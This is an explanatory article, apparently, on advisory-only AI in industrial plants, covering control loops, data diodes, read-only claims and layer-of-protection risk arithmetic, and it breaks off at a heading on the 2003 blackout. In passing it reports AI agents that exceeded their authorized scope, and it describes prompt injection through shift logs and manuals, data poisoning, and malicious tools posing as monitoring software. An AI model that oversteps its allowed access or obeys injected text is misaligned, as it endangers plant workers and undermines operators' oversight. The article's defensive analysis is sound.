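# Advisory-only AI for industrial plants, without write access to control systems

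## What advisory-only AI is and where it sits in a plant

An advisory-only AI system reads data from an industrial plant, such as a refinery, power station, chemical works or waterworks, and gives the people who run the plant forecasts, diagnoses or recommendations. It lacks write access, the technical ability to change a target value, command, program or configuration in the control system. An operator decides whether to take the advice and enters any change through a separate system. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or change a plant's physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT.

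Software has long helped operators make decisions. Critical infrastructure has used statistical models and machine learning for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Language models and software agents that can start actions on their own are newer, and they make it more important to know exactly what a given system can access.

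### The control loop

In a hypothetical refinery, a gas-fired heater warms oil as it runs through tubes inside a firebox, where the gas burns. The oil should come out at 350 °C. A sensor measures the outlet temperature, and a controller compares it with the target, called the set point, and works out how far to open the gas valve. The valve, which is an actuator, moves, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures again. This cycle is called a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People choose the set point and monitor the process, but they take no part in the individual cycles.

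Loops can also be nested. The heater needs air as well as gas, and a second sensor in the chimney measures how much oxygen the flame has left unused. An oxygen controller compares that reading with its own set point, say 3%. Its output is the set point of another controller, which adjusts a steel damper in the air duct until the air flow matches. A person or any software that can change the oxygen set point from 3% to 2% can therefore move the damper remotely.

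Operators monitor the process and enter new set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. A separate database, the historian, stores time-stamped measurements.

NIST also describes a simpler arrangement in which sensors have no direct connection to any actuator. The readings go to a monitoring station, where a person studies them and acts. NIST still counts this monitoring as OT because its likely purpose is to let someone respond to what it finds. Advisory-only AI is a more elaborate version of that monitoring station.

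### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly sort the equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The model runs from the machinery at the bottom to the business at the top. The levels below follow CISA's version, with the heater added.

| Level | What sits there | At the heater |
|---|---|---|
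| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Thermometer, oxygen sensor, gas valve, air damper |
| 1 | Local controllers | Temperature, oxygen and air-flow controllers |
| 2 | Local supervision: control system servers and operator screens | The screen where an operator changes the oxygen set point |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: historians, production management | Years of stored temperatures, flows and oxygen readings |
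| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Fuel accounts, maintenance orders, production plans |

Some versions of the model reserve Level 0 for the physical process and put the sensors at Level 1. Real plants are also less neatly divided into levels. In NIST's example of a control centre, the historian shares a local network with the operator screens and engineering workstations.

The levels are useful because firewall rules can be based on them. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. Many sites also add a demilitarized zone between the business network and the plant. This is a buffer network whose servers pass data across so that the two sides never connect directly.

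The historian is the natural data source for an advisory system because it already holds the measurements, and software that reads a copy of them doesn't need to contact a controller. CISA places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly in the business networks at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

However, the level a system runs on does not determine what it may do, so one has to trace its connections and permissions. Some modern Level 1 controllers run small trained models that balance loads as part of control. A model on a business server can reach the set points if somebody has opened a path, while a model running beside the operator screens can have no such path.

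### Three grades of authority

If the software calculates that the heater's oxygen set point should drop from 3.0% to 2.1%, what happens next depends on the authority the plant has given it.

In an advisory-only arrangement, the software displays the figure 2.1, and the operator decides whether to type it into the control screen. In an approve-to-execute arrangement, the software displays the figure next to a button and writes the new set point itself when the operator presses the button. Under bounded automation, the software writes the set point without needing approval each time, within limits that other equipment enforces. For example, the controller might reject any value below 2%.

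**Approve-to-execute already has a write path**, which makes it very different from advisory-only AI for the plant, though the operator may see little difference between pressing a button and typing a number. For the button to work, the software needs a live connection to the control system and an account with permission to change set points, and both exist around the clock. The approval is a condition in a program, so a bug that skips it, or an intruder who takes over the account, can change the set point with no operator involved. In an advisory-only system, the same bug puts a wrong number on a display. Somebody may believe that number, but a person can compare it with other instruments before acting on it. In its wiring, approve-to-execute is much closer to bounded automation than to advice.

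People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both advisory AI and AI that can change control systems. CISA applies it to passive systems, whose recommendations go through a plant's ordinary change procedure, and to active systems, which update control logic but include points at which a person can intervene. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the phrase as close to meaningless and distinguishes two kinds of loop that it conflates. An information loop keeps a person aware of events, normally without requiring them to act, while a control loop issues instructions by default. More broadly, the paper argues that most AI decision systems, in fields such as healthcare and finance, contain no loop at all, because nothing routinely flows back from the decision to the sources of the data.

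That last objection doesn't apply to an industrial plant, because its loops are physical and an engineer can draw them. We can therefore ask something more exact than whether a human is "in the loop". We can ask whether a person makes the change the AI recommends or only approves it before the system sends it to the actuator.

Other papers divide the scale differently. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial language-model advice, uses the labels advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in manufacturing, has five levels, from assistants for human operators, through agents that complete well-defined tasks independently, to agents that improve their own skills. These levels rank capability, which is separate from authority. A very capable model can have no write access, while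 the heater's temperature controller has full write access to the gas valve and almost no intelligence.

### Kinds of advisory system

Early fault warning software works on the scale of minutes, checking live measurements for patterns that tend to precede trouble. Honeywell released one such product, the Experion Operations Assistant, in April 2026. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would normally have gone off, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). That figure comes from Honeywell, and an operator would also want to know how often the software gives false warnings.

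Because faults are rare, even a program with a low error rate can raise far more false warnings than real ones. A program that checks a heater every ten minutes makes 4,320 checks in a 30-day month. If it raises a false warning on half a percent of them, the operator gets about 22 false warnings. If the heater has one real fault that month and the program catches it, only roughly one warning in 23 is worth acting on, which gives the operator a reason to ignore them all.

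Maintenance forecasts predict machine failures weeks ahead. In a fictional case from CISA, a plant wants 30 days' notice of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A false alarm usually leads the plant to replace a part too early, while a missed failure means an unplanned stop. A technician normally has time to inspect the generator before anyone spends money, which gives the plant a chance to catch a false alarm. The characteristic weakness of these forecasts is model drift, the loss of accuracy as a plant departs from the conditions in the training data. Drift can go unnoticed for a long time because each forecast can only be checked weeks later, and when a part is replaced early, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted.

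Set-point recommendation comes closest to control, because an operator can enter the recommended number unchanged. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an older but well-documented example, a system for optimizing combustion in coal-fired power stations that was deployed at four plants in China. Optimizing such a unit involves 70 to 100 continuous control variables. The developers could not let a half-trained program experiment on a working boiler, so they trained it on stored records of human operators' actions and a simulator learned from the same records. The objective gave a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. Breaking safety limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature incurred penalties, and the expected total of these penalties had to stay below a threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average, a policy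 can meet it and still occasionally break a limit.

The typical error of such a system is to recommend settings that the records do not cover. A model can predict an excellent result for an untried combination of settings because no data contradict the prediction. To counter this, Zhan and colleagues added small random disturbances to the simulator's inputs and discarded results where its output varied widely. They also penalized simulated situations that were far from the recorded ones. The heater's model has the same problem. Operators sensibly avoid running the heater at around 1% oxygen, where a mistake would do the most harm, so its historian holds hardly any data at that level, compared with thousands of hours at around 3%.

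Language-model assistants answer questions in prose. An operator might type that the heater's oxygen alarm has come on and ask what to check first, and the assistant would draw on the alarm log and the manual to reply. Honeywell's product does some of this, using language models on knowledge captured at the site. These assistants can fabricate a plausible answer. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the night shift may get a different reply from the day shift to the same question. An assistant can also identify a fault correctly and still give bad advice. Misra and colleagues describe a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommends a step that breaks procedure or relies on a suspect flow measurement. Such errors are harder to count than false alarms because a single reply can contain both correct and incorrect statements.

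### The heater in numbers

The heater burns natural gas, which is mostly methane. Each molecule of methane needs two of oxygen:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O

Air is about 21% oxygen, so a cubic metre of methane needs about 9.5 cubic metres of air. No burner mixes the two perfectly, and operators therefore supply somewhat more. If *e* is the excess as a fraction of the air strictly needed, the share of oxygen in the dry flue gas is

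O₂ = 2*e* / (8.52 + 9.52*e*)

Excess air of 15% leaves 3.0% oxygen in the chimney, and 10% leaves 2.1%. These are the two set points used above.

The AI reads temperatures, flows and flue-gas oxygen from a copy of the historian's data and recommends going from the first to the second. This saves fuel because surplus air enters cold and leaves hot, and burning gas supplies that heat. The change cuts the air supply by about 0.48 cubic metres for every cubic metre of methane. If the flue gas leaves 300 °C hotter than the air came in, that air would have carried off about 190 kilojoules, against the 35.8 megajoules that the methane releases. The saving is therefore about 0.5% of the fuel, or some 50 kilowatts for a heater that burns 10 megawatts of gas. Zhan and colleagues estimate that the same gain in combustion efficiency on a 600-megawatt coal unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

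When the air supply falls below the optimum, some of the gas leaves the flame unburned. It can collect in the firebox and explode when it meets fresh air and a source of ignition. Because the gas and air mix imperfectly, parts of the firebox run short of air while the average reading in the chimney still shows spare oxygen.

For this reason the heater has an independent trip, which is a simple safety instrumented system. NIST describes such a system as sensors, a logic unit and final control elements that bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a set threshold. These systems are often separate from the ordinary controls so that they keep working if those controls fail, though some newer designs allow the two to communicate. The heater's trip is separate, with its own air-flow sensor, logic and shut-off valves, and it cuts the gas when the air falls below a fixed proportion of what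 the flame needs. Neither the AI nor the operator's set-point screen can change that limit. A successful trip still stops production, so a bad recommendation can be costly even when nobody gets hurt.

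## What a one-way connection prevents and what it leaves open

The heater's AI is advisory-only as long as no system it can reach accepts commands from it. Plants can ensure this in several ways, which differ in what would stop a faulty AI, or an intruder who had taken over its server, from changing a set point. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What enforces the limit | A single failure that undoes it |
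|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's tendency to follow instructions | One output that disregards the instruction |
| Restricted tool list | The program that runs the model's requests | One tool that can do more than its developer intended |
| Read-only account | The server that holds the data | One wrong permission |
| Brokered copy of the data | A firewall between the plant and the copy | One wrong firewall rule |
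| Data diode | Hardware that can carry signals in only one direction | A second connection that bypasses it |

### From instructions to hardware

Developers can give a language model a standing instruction never to change a set point, and the model will normally comply. But the instruction is only more text in the model's input, alongside the operator's question and the alarm log, and no other component checks the result. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents exceeded the scope people had authorized, which is a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model.

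A tool list is one such limit. A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program reads that text and runs any function it names that is on the list of allowed functions, or tools. If the heater's assistant has a tool for fetching temperatures but none for writing set points, a request to write one fails however it is worded. An overly broad tool can weaken this limit. For example, a developer may add a tool that runs any database command because it is handy for reading data, but some database commands also write data. The list also restricts only the model, so an intruder who controls the server can ignore it and use the program's own passwords.

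A read-only account is safer because the historian, which is a separate machine from the AI's server, checks each request against the account's permissions. It refuses to write even if an intruder controls the AI's server. However, an administrator might grant the account write access while troubleshooting a fault and forget to revoke it, leaving a write path that nobody may notice for years. The AI also keeps a live connection into the plant network, so an intruder could exploit any flaw in the historian's login software.

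With a brokered copy, the AI has no connection to the plant network. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which describes this arrangement. The plant's historian sends its data to a second historian in the demilitarized zone, which business systems query using strong authentication. CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the plant.

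The word "brokered" can be confusing here because NCSC uses "brokered connection" for a different arrangement, in which an intermediary relays an outside party's session to a device inside the plant, for example so that a vendor can repair it remotely. This gives the outside party supervised access into the plant. If a supplier says its AI has brokered access, the plant needs to ask whether the broker holds a copy of the data or relays a connection.

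A firewall rule that allows only outbound connections still lets data back into the plant. Most data transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms each batch of data, and firewalls that track connections let these replies in automatically. The rule controls which side can open a connection, but once it is open, both sides can send data. Software on the plant side has to process whatever comes back, and a flaw in that software could give an intruder a way in.

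A data diode physically removes the return path. In a common design, a light source on the plant side shines through an optical fibre onto a detector on the other side, and the plant side has no detector. No change of settings can reverse the data flow, which the NCSC gives as the main advantage. A plant under attack can cut all its other connections and leave the diode running, so engineers outside can still see the heater's readings.

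According to NCSC, a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. Some sites install a pair of diodes facing opposite ways, with software to match requests and replies. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern because the pair amounts to a two-way link. It suggests considering diodes where the threat or the possible harm is high. Elsewhere, a plant might settle for network rules and a protocol such as UDP, which needs no replies.

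The usual way to defeat a diode is to use another connection that bypasses it. If the AI's supplier keeps a remote support connection to the plant's historian, the plant has a two-way link alongside the one-way link. Some connections are hard to find. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside the plant, which may not appear on any network diagram.

### One reading on two routes

Suppose the sensor in the heater's chimney measures 3.0% oxygen at 14:00:00. The oxygen controller acts on the value, and the historian stores it with that timestamp. All of this takes place on the plant network and would happen without any AI.

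Under a brokered copy, the plant's historian then opens a connection through the firewall and sends the reading to the second historian, which confirms receipt. If no confirmation comes, the plant's historian sends the reading again, so gaps left by network faults are filled later. The AI runs on a business server. It logs in to the second historian, fetches the last few hours of data, calculates that 2.1% would save fuel and sends that figure to a display.

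The display has to be on the AI's side of the firewall, which in practice means an extra screen in the control room, connected to the business network but not to the control system. The advice can get back into the plant only through the operator, who reads the figure, looks at the flame and the other instruments, and then either turns to the control screen and types 2.1 or decides against it.

With a diode, the historian passes the reading to a sending server, which transmits it through the diode to a receiving server outside. The receiving server stores it in the second historian. The rest of the route is the same, but the plant side gets no confirmation that the reading arrived.

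The receiver on a one-way link cannot request a lost message again, so engineers send everything more than once. One reading every ten seconds makes 8,640 readings a day. If the link loses one message in 10,000, the receiver will miss about one reading a day. Sending each reading twice reduces the loss to one in 100 million, or about one reading every 32 years, if losses are independent. Often they are not, because a server that is restarting will miss both messages. The sending server also numbers its messages so that the receiver can at least detect a gap.

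A more serious problem is that the link can fail without anyone inside the plant getting an error message. If the receiving server stops at 14:00, the newest value in the copy remains 3.0%, and an hour later the AI may still be recommending 2.1% based on it. The remedy is to send the current time through the diode every few seconds and blank the advice whenever the latest time stamp is more than, say, a minute old.

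The AI also can't request anything through a diode. If its developers decide the model needs the fuel pressure, somebody inside the plant has to add that measurement to the outgoing data. This is inconvenient, but it means a plant employee approves every new measurement that leaves.

Control rooms are short of space, and operators would rather have everything on one screen. CISA suggests that dashboards tracking an AI's performance should ideally appear within the existing operator screens. For an AI outside the plant, that would require an inbound connection, which the diode blocks. A plant can instead run the AI inside its own network, but the AI is then much closer to the controllers, and its isolation again depends on software settings. In the same guidance, CISA prefers one-way transfer, so a plant may have to choose between that and a single screen.

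### A separate channel for monitoring

The process industry has a general design, called NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), for getting data out of plants without disturbing them. NAMUR is an association of companies that use automation in process plants. In a conventional plant, data move up level by level, and much of what modern instruments record never reaches the top. For instance, the heater's oxygen sensor may record its own temperature and wear, while the controller needs only the oxygen figure. *MTP and NOA* (2021), a report by NAMUR and three other German organizations, calls such data "stranded data".

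NOA adds a second channel that carries such data from the instruments to monitoring software and leaves the existing control system unchanged. NAMUR says the channel has no impact on the automation system and suits both old and new plants. The extra data would help an advisory AI judge whether a sensor's reading of 3.0% is trustworthy, because it includes the sensor's record of its own condition.

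A security gateway between the control area and the monitoring area is supposed to prevent any effect on the process, according to the trade magazine Process Technology Online. Another trade magazine, CPP, describes a "symbolic data diode" that lets data out but gives no access to the process. Because the diode is called "symbolic", the term describes only what the gateway is meant to achieve, and a buyer still has to find out whether a particular product does this with one-way hardware or with software rules.

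NOA also has an optional return route. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* summarizes the NAMUR recommendation that defines it. Monitoring software outside the control system sends a request, which passes through a fixed series of steps: authentication and authorization, verification, mapping, acceptance, and verification of the mapping. For the heater, these steps would presumably confirm that the request comes from the approved AI server, check that 2.1% is an allowable value, and translate "heater oxygen target" into the control system's internal name for that set point. The monitoring software receives updates on the request's progress but no information about the plant's internal design.

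These checks are far better than an open connection. However, the recommendation is meant to return requests to the control system in a highly automated way, so operators who install this route have built a write path, and an AI connected to it is no longer advisory-only. A "NOA-compliant" system may or may not be able to write, so operators have to check which parts of NOA it includes.

### When "read-only" is untrue

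A supplier may call a product read-only just because it never sends write commands, even if the equipment at the other end would accept them. Many controllers still use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 in which read and write requests travel over the same connection and differ by a code number. The original version doesn't check who sent a request. A monitoring program that can read the oxygen set point from the heater's controller may therefore be able to change it over the same connection, with only the program's own code to prevent that.

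The NCSC recommends keeping such protocols within isolated parts of the plant network and replacing them with secured versions over time. Some firewalls can also inspect the contents of each message and block write commands while letting reads through. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read all of it.

An AI's account might be read-only on the controllers and still be able to influence them through another system, because each system has its own permissions. For example, some historians can send calculated targets back to the controllers, and the account might be able to change those targets in the historian. NCSC's broader rule is that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over plant equipment. Checking this requires tracing every connection to its endpoint.

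Software can also inherit write access from a person. The engineer who maintains the heater's controllers is authorized to change their control logic and has the programming software on her workstation. If she installs an AI assistant there to help with her reports, it normally runs under her account. If the assistant can operate other programs on the workstation, it then has her write access, though nobody decided to grant it, and the controllers can't distinguish its commands from hers. The safest solution is to run the assistant on a machine that has no programming software. CISA also recommends that logs identify an AI separately from people and other machines, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent the AI from changing the control logic.

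Attackers have exploited people's trust in monitoring software. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US agencies published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are the small industrial computers that run many control loops. The agencies warn of hostile tools, developed with AI assistance, that resemble ordinary monitoring software. The tools can read a controller's memory, configuration and program, and can also write to all three. The main targets include energy, water, chemical and manufacturing sites in the United States.

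NSA and its partners judge that the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption and are using read access to learn how their targets work. Read access is therefore useful to an attacker long before any write command. Countermeasures include keeping controllers off the internet, turning on their built-in write protection, using one-way gateways for historian connections, and raising an alert for write commands outside planned maintenance.

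Staff at a plant with an advisory AI expect to see new software reading plant data, so a malicious program posing as a monitoring tool is harder to spot. If the AI reads only a copy of the data, delivered through a broker or diode, any supposed monitoring program that contacts a controller directly is immediately suspicious.

Engineers can test a claim that a product is read-only. On a test bench with the same type of controller as the plant uses, they can log in with the AI's account, try to change a harmless value and confirm that the command is refused. They should repeat the test after every update, because permissions may have changed since installation.

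### What remains with a perfect one-way link

If the diode works flawlessly and no other connection exists, nobody outside can send a command to the plant over the network. The diode does not affect how much work the plant's equipment does to supply the data, who sees the data outside the plant, or whether the AI's advice is sound.

**Load on old equipment** arises on the plant side, before the data reach the diode. The heater might have 40 measurements on an old serial line that carries 9,600 bits, or about 960 bytes, per second. If each request and its answer take about 20 bytes, collecting all 40 every ten seconds uses 8% of the line. Collecting them every second, as an AI developer might like, would use 83% and leave little room for the traffic the plant depends on. In CISA's fictional generator case, the plant sets a ceiling of 80% of network bandwidth.

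The simplest countermeasure is to take the AI's data from the historian, which has already collected them, instead of polling the instruments again. If the model needs faster readings, engineers can cap the polling rate and measure the effect on a test system before they connect the real one.

**Exposure of plant data** is a risk that the diode itself does nothing to reduce, because its purpose is to send data out. A few readings can reveal a lot. Suppose the heater burns 10 megawatts of gas, 85% of the heat reaches the oil, and the oil enters at 200 °C and leaves at 350 °C without boiling. Heating a kilogram of such oil by one degree takes about 2.6 kilojoules, so the flow of oil is

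8,500 kW / (2.6 kJ/kg°C × 150 °C) ≈ 22 kg/s

or nearly 1,900 tonnes a day. An outsider who obtained the gas flow and two temperatures could therefore track the unit's output, which would interest competitors and oil traders.

CISA is more concerned about engineering documents such as network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams, because they stay useful to an attacker for years. A temperature reading normally loses its value much sooner, but traces of it may persist in a model trained on it. Collecting all this information in one place also makes a targeted attack easier to plan.

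The plant can reduce this risk by sending less data. The heater's AI needs perhaps a dozen measurements to advise on combustion air, and it does not need details of how the trip is wired. Contracts can forbid the supplier from training its models on the plant's data, and CISA suggests asking whether the supplier can run the system on the plant's premises without continuous internet access. Running it there protects the data better than a contract does, but the plant then has to maintain the hardware.

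**Corrupted inputs** pass through a diode as easily as correct ones. Air sometimes leaks into a heater through gaps in its casing above the flame, which raises the oxygen reading in the chimney without helping the gas to burn. If the leak equals 5% of the air the flame needs, the sensor can read 3.0% when the burners have only 10% excess air, which would give a reading of 2.1% without the leak. If an AI then recommends lowering the reading to 2.1%, following its advice would leave the burners with only 5% excess air. That corresponds to 1.1% oxygen, close to the level that operators avoid.

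An intruder on the plant network could cause the same error deliberately by falsifying readings. Someone with access to the stored records could also alter the data used to train the next version of the model, an attack called data poisoning.

NCSC recommends checking data at network boundaries against a description of known good data and rejecting the rest. Such a check would stop an oxygen reading of −40%, but it would accept the false 3.0%, which looks normal. To catch that, the plant has to compare different instruments. The chimney reading implies about 10.9 cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of gas, while the flow meters should show about 10.5. Two slightly inaccurate meters could account for this 4% difference, so the comparison would reliably reveal only a larger leak. A carbon monoxide sensor would be more useful, because carbon monoxide rises sharply when a flame runs short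 of air. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, including human senses.

**Hostile text** is a problem for assistants based on language models. The model receives its instructions, the operator's question and any documents it is given as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from information. A passage in a shift log, maintenance report or supplier's manual can therefore change the advice, whether someone planted it or wrote it carelessly. Security specialists call the deliberate version prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the risks specific to AI. A diode does not protect against this, because the log leaves the plant by the same route as the temperature readings, and the manual may come from outside the plant.

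Plants can limit the assistant to documents that a named person has approved, and can require it to show the passage behind each piece of advice so that the operator can read the original. Filters for suspicious text help somewhat, but nobody has shown one that catches everything. For numerical advice, a small conventional program between the model and the display offers stronger protection by withholding any oxygen set point outside a fixed range, for example 2% to 5%. Text in a log can't alter that range. But a recommendation of 2.1% would still reach the display, and it may be right or wrong depending on the state of the heater, so the operator has to judge it.

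## How wrong advice can cause physical harm through an operator

An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation sends the heater the same command that an AI with write access would have sent. This leads to an accident only if the change is dangerous in the heater's current state and the remaining safeguards fail.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. In the heater with the leaking casing, a misleading reading of 3.0% oxygen leads the AI to recommend 2.1%. The AI has made the same recommendation many times before and has usually been right. The operator checks the control screen, which also shows 3.0%, but this doesn't confirm the reading because both figures come from the same sensor. The operator then enters 2.1, which cuts the burners' excess air from 10% to 5%.

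Nothing happens at first, because the flame still has slightly more air than it needs. Hours later the plant needs more heat, and the gas flow rises by 8% a few seconds before the damper can follow. With 10% excess air, the flame would still have had about 2% to spare, but with 5% it is almost 3% short, and unburned gas starts to leave the flame. The operator may not connect this to the bad advice, because the heater didn't need the safety margin it removed until much later.

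### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers estimate how often such a sequence will end in an accident using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They pick an initiating event, estimate how many times a year it happens, and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when it is needed:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

They then compare the result with a target. If the initiating event is a person's mistake, its frequency is the number of times a year someone does the task multiplied by the probability of error each time.

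*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) sets out the conditions a safeguard must meet to count as a layer. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote it after about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot and exploded. A layer must be able to prevent the accident without help, be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, and be testable. It must also be complete, so an alarm counts only together with the operator who hears it, the screen, and the valve or pump the operator uses.

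People can therefore appear in the calculation as a cause of the accident or as a protection against it. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) defends using people as protection, partly because an operator can recognize a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. However, he wants operators to practise each response until they fail less than one time in ten, which may require each operator to do a drill for each alarm every year. The UK guidance allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm that comes through the ordinary control system.

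Advisory AI doesn't count as a protection layer under these rules. The UK guidance describes some simpler aids as useful, such as software that schedules tank transfers and alarms that operators set to remind themselves when a transfer is nearly finished. It does not accept them as protection layers, because they rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. An analyst may credit them only with making the operator more reliable. The guidance also warns analysts to look for operators who have come to rely on such an aid to know when to act.

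The guidance limits how reliable an analyst can assume the operator and the aids are. Unless the whole control system, including the people who help to run it, meets the standard for safety equipment, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years, even if the system's record is better. A supplier's claim that its advice is almost never wrong doesn't change this limit.

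### The heater's accident rate

The following figures are hypothetical. A real plant would have to measure them, including how often its operators accept wrong advice.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 2% of them are wrong. Operators accept 30% of the wrong ones, and 5% of the accepted errors are hazardous. The number of hazardous changes is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.3 per year

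or about one every three years. Two layers remain, which are the operator's response to a carbon monoxide alarm and the automatic trip. If each fails one time in ten, the accident rate is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 per year

or one accident in about 330 years. If the AI had write access, all 20 errors a year would take effect, and one of them would be hazardous. The same two layers would reduce this to 0.01 accidents per year, or one a century. The operator's review of the advice therefore cuts the accident rate by a factor of 3.3.

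This comparison assumes that operators are equally likely to accept hazardous and harmless errors. They would probably reject more of the obvious mistakes, such as a recommendation to run at 0.5% oxygen. If they accepted only 10% of hazardous errors, the accident rate would fall to 0.001. But the error caused by the leaking casing looks like ordinary good advice, and operators might accept nearly all errors of that kind, which would remove almost all the benefit of the review.

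The comparison also assumes that the AI makes the same number of changes in both cases. Software that adjusted the set point every ten minutes would make more than 52,000 changes a year, more than any operator would want to enter by hand. Its accident rate could be much higher than 0.01, although many of its errors would be repeats of the same error.

Even 0.003 is high by the UK guidance's standards. For an accident that kills one person, its table of tolerable frequencies starts at one in 10,000 years, and that is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If every heater accident killed one person, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 300 demands to meet that frequency. Commercial pressure to run with less air makes this more important, because each recommendation that saves fuel also reduces the margin.

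### Loss of independence

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is correct only if the alarm response and the trip fail independently of each other and of the original error. Otherwise the analyst needs the probability that the alarm response fails given that the operator has accepted wrong advice, which may be much higher than 0.1.

Suppose the carbon monoxide alarm sounds and the operator asks the AI what is wrong. The AI still has the false oxygen reading of 3.0% in its recent data, so it replies that the burners had plenty of air and that the carbon monoxide sensor has probably failed. The operator decides to wait for a technician. The same error has caused both the review of the advice and the response to the alarm to fail. If this happens every time, the trip is the only remaining safeguard, and the accident rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per year.

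| Accidents per year (hypothetical) | Alarm response independent of the AI | AI always misleads the alarm response |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Write access | 0.01 | 0.1 |

**An advisory system that also misleads the alarm response is three times as dangerous as a system with write access and both layers intact.** This arguably compares a bad advisory system with a good automatic one. Within each column, the system with write access is 3.3 times as dangerous as the advisory one, and an AI with write access could also persuade an operator to ignore an alarm.

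However, LOPA's rules give analysts a reason to compare across the columns. According to Bridges, an operator whose error started the event can't count as protection later in the same event, because the cause of the error may still be present. His examples include fatigue, distraction and faulty instructions, and wrong advice from an AI is much like a faulty instruction. In the advisory system, the operator typed the wrong set point, so a strict analyst would give no credit for that operator's alarm response. In the system with write access, the software made the error, so the operator's response to an independent alarm can still count.

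Similarly, under the *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, an operator's response to a separate alarm may count as a layer of protection if a tank gauge fails, but it may not count if the problem began when the operator didn't stop filling the tank on time.

The strict rule is deliberately cautious, since people do sometimes correct their own mistakes. The human check reduces risk only to the extent that it stays independent of the AI. If *q* is the probability that the alarm response fails after the operator has accepted wrong advice, the advisory system has 0.03*q* accidents a year. This exceeds the 0.01 for write access with intact layers when *q* is above one third. The advisory system is therefore safer only if operators who have accepted wrong advice still respond correctly to more than two alarms in three.

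Independence can also fail through shared equipment. If the heater's low-oxygen alarm is set at 1.5%, it should sound after the wrong change, when the true oxygen level is 1.1%. But the alarm uses the same sensor as the AI, and the leak makes that sensor read 2.1%, so the alarm stays silent. The UK guidance excludes such an alarm for this reason. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated a real case at a unit that recovers petrol vapour. Its *Overfill of vapour recovery units* reports that the overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so when that system failed, the protection failed too and petrol escaped.

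An operator's independence is harder to show than a sensor's. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, says LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems in which failures depend on one another. HSE refuses to credit an operator's response as an independent layer if it relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or if the operator has other demands on their time. Chambers also criticizes analyses done entirely at a desk, because the analysts may not know how operators actually work. An analysis of advisory AI could easily have this flaw. For example, it might assume that operators check every recommendation because the official procedure requires it, when operators on night shifts check hardly any.

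The most direct remedy is to keep the AI out of the alarm response. Bridges recommends that operators be able to open a short troubleshooting guide for each critical alarm from the control screen, with steps for deciding whether the alarm is real and finding its cause. Because engineers write the guide in advance, a later error in the AI's data can't change it. A plant can also use a separate carbon monoxide sensor and have a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, respond to the alarm.

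### Faults that nobody reports

An AI can also contribute to an accident by failing to report a fault. Operators who are used to its warnings may take silence to mean that all is well, which CISA lists among the risks of depending on AI. Withholding write access doesn't prevent this, because the fault grows until it sets off an alarm or a trip, without anyone entering a wrong command.

Suppose that operators working alone miss 10% of slowly developing faults, and that the AI misses 20% of them. If the operators keep watching as carefully as before, and whether they miss a fault is independent of whether the AI does, 2% go unnoticed. If they leave the watching to the AI, 20% go unnoticed, twice as many as before the plant installed it. A real plant would probably fall in between. Some faults, such as a slowly drifting sensor, are hard for both to spot, so more than 2% would go unnoticed even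 with careful operators.

Silence is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the AI has checked the heater and found nothing wrong or that the AI has stopped working.

### The blackout of August 2003

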